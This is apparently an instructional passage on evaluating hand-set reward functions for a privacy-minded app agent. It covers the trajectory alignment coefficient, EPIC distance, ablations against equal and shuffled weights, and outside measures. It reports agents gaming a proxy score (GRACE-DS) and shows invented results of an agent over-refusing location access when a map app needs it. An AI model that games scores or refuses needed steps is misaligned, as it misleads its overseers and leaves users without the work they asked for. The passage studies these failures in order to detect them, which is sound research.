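P is the number of pairs with the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number with opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the runs in each pair start from the same state.

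Here are four invented runs in the user's order of preference, with their totals under the original table and under one where refusing scores 0.5.

| Run | Original total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse location, log out, finish | 15 | 11.5 |
| Grant location, log out, finish | 11 | 11 |
| Refuse location, enter two optional details, finish | 10 | 6.5 |
| Refuse three location requests, never finish | 12 | 1.5 |

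The original table gets four of the six pairs right and two wrong, so its coefficient is 0.33. The revised table gets all six right, so its coefficient is 1. This is encouraging because the revision was based on the question about failed bookings, not on these runs. But a random ordering of four runs has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. A designer who keeps adjusting the scores until they match needs new runs for a fair test.

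Designers seem to choose better reward functions with this coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the ranking they had to match came from the task's own performance measure, so it was more consistent than a real person's ranking would be.

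In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, choosing eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the total reward of every run compared, and one group could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on that group's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Choosing weights was slow in both groups, with an average of 44 adjustments in one and 50 in the other.

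Good agreement on a fixed set of runs can also break down later. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimising a reward changes the agent's behaviour, which may lead it into situations the test set doesn't cover. The designer can partly address this by asking the user to rank runs from the trained agent as well.

If two designers write separate tables, EPIC distance, the measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced, can compare them without training an agent. It first removes any differences due to potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance of

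$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that are identical or differ only in scale have a distance of 0. A small distance between two tables shows that their designers agree, but both designers could be wrong about the user. To test for that, they need a trusted reward to compare with, which they usually don't have.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, but the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.1, it is at least 160 times the overall size of the rewards, while an agent that earned a reward of that overall size at every step would collect a total of only 100 times that size. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no such limit under their definition of worst-case loss, which also covers policies that are not optimal.

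### Equal and shuffled weights

After these checks, the designer has to find out whether the weights do anything useful in training. That takes at least two comparisons, one with equal weights and one with the same weights assigned to the wrong actions. For a preference loss, they might look like this:

| Step | Hand-set | Equal | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse location access | 4 | 2 | 1 |
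| Turn off tracking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Log out | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Book as a guest | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Every column averages 2, so if the four steps are equally common in the recordings, the versions differ only in how they distribute the weight among the steps. If some steps are more common, the designer has to rescale the weights to keep the average over all recorded steps, and therefore the effective β, the same. The ablation by Lin and colleagues includes an unweighted version but no shuffled one, and the unweighted version also has a higher average weight because the original weights never exceed 1.

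If the hand-set weights beat equal weights but do no better than shuffled ones, the designer's judgement about which steps matter has added nothing. If they beat both, the placement of the weights matters, but other values, such as 3, 3, 1 and 1, might have worked just as well. A single shuffle can also do well or badly by chance. Even if placement made no difference, the hand-set weights would beat every one of nine random shuffles one time in ten.

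The designer can test the weights by halving and doubling each one, with several training runs per setting. If the results barely change, the designer can stop tuning, but the table may still be wrong, because every version tested rewards the same actions. If only a narrow range works, the weights may be fitted to one model and one length of training, as in the study by Booth and colleagues.

### Measuring what the table does not score

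Because the table rewards refusals, the designer also needs a measure that had no part in training, such as the number of personal details that reach the app. The following results are invented:

| Result | Equal | Shuffled | Hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location requests refused | 60% | 62% | 85% |
| Optional details disclosed per errand | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Errands completed | 80% | 79% | 74% |
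| Location refused when a map app needs it | 30% | 31% | 70% |

The hand-set weights taught the agent to refuse, and the shuffled version shows that their placement caused this. But the user still disclosed almost as much as before and got fewer errands done, so a designer who measured only refusals would have mistaken the weights for a success.

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) scored data-science agents with weights fixed in advance (55% for performance, 15% for planning and 30% for code) and measured the final result with a separate hidden test. Of seven ways of organising the work, letting agents work without defined stages earned the highest average score, 0.647, and the worst hidden-test result, 0.527. The method with the best hidden-test result, 0.754, scored only 0.600. Much of the gap came from attempts that earned credit along the way but never produced a valid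 submission. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the score, it rose by at most 0.014 and the hidden-test result fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They did not train the agents on the score, so training might widen the gap.

An outside measure has flaws too. A count of disclosed details treats a birthday and a home address as equally sensitive, and it favours an agent that gives up before reaching the form. The designer therefore also has to count completed errands, as Tang and colleagues did.

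The last row of the invented results covers a situation where following the rule does not serve its purpose. This test needs the comparison with equal weights because, if both agents refused location access in map apps 70% of the time, the cause would more likely be the recordings or the base model than the weights. The shared tablet, the new tracking setting and the one-time exception need the same comparison, each in many variations. Even 59 varied errands without a wrong refusal would only rule out a failure rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence, and only for errands like those tested.
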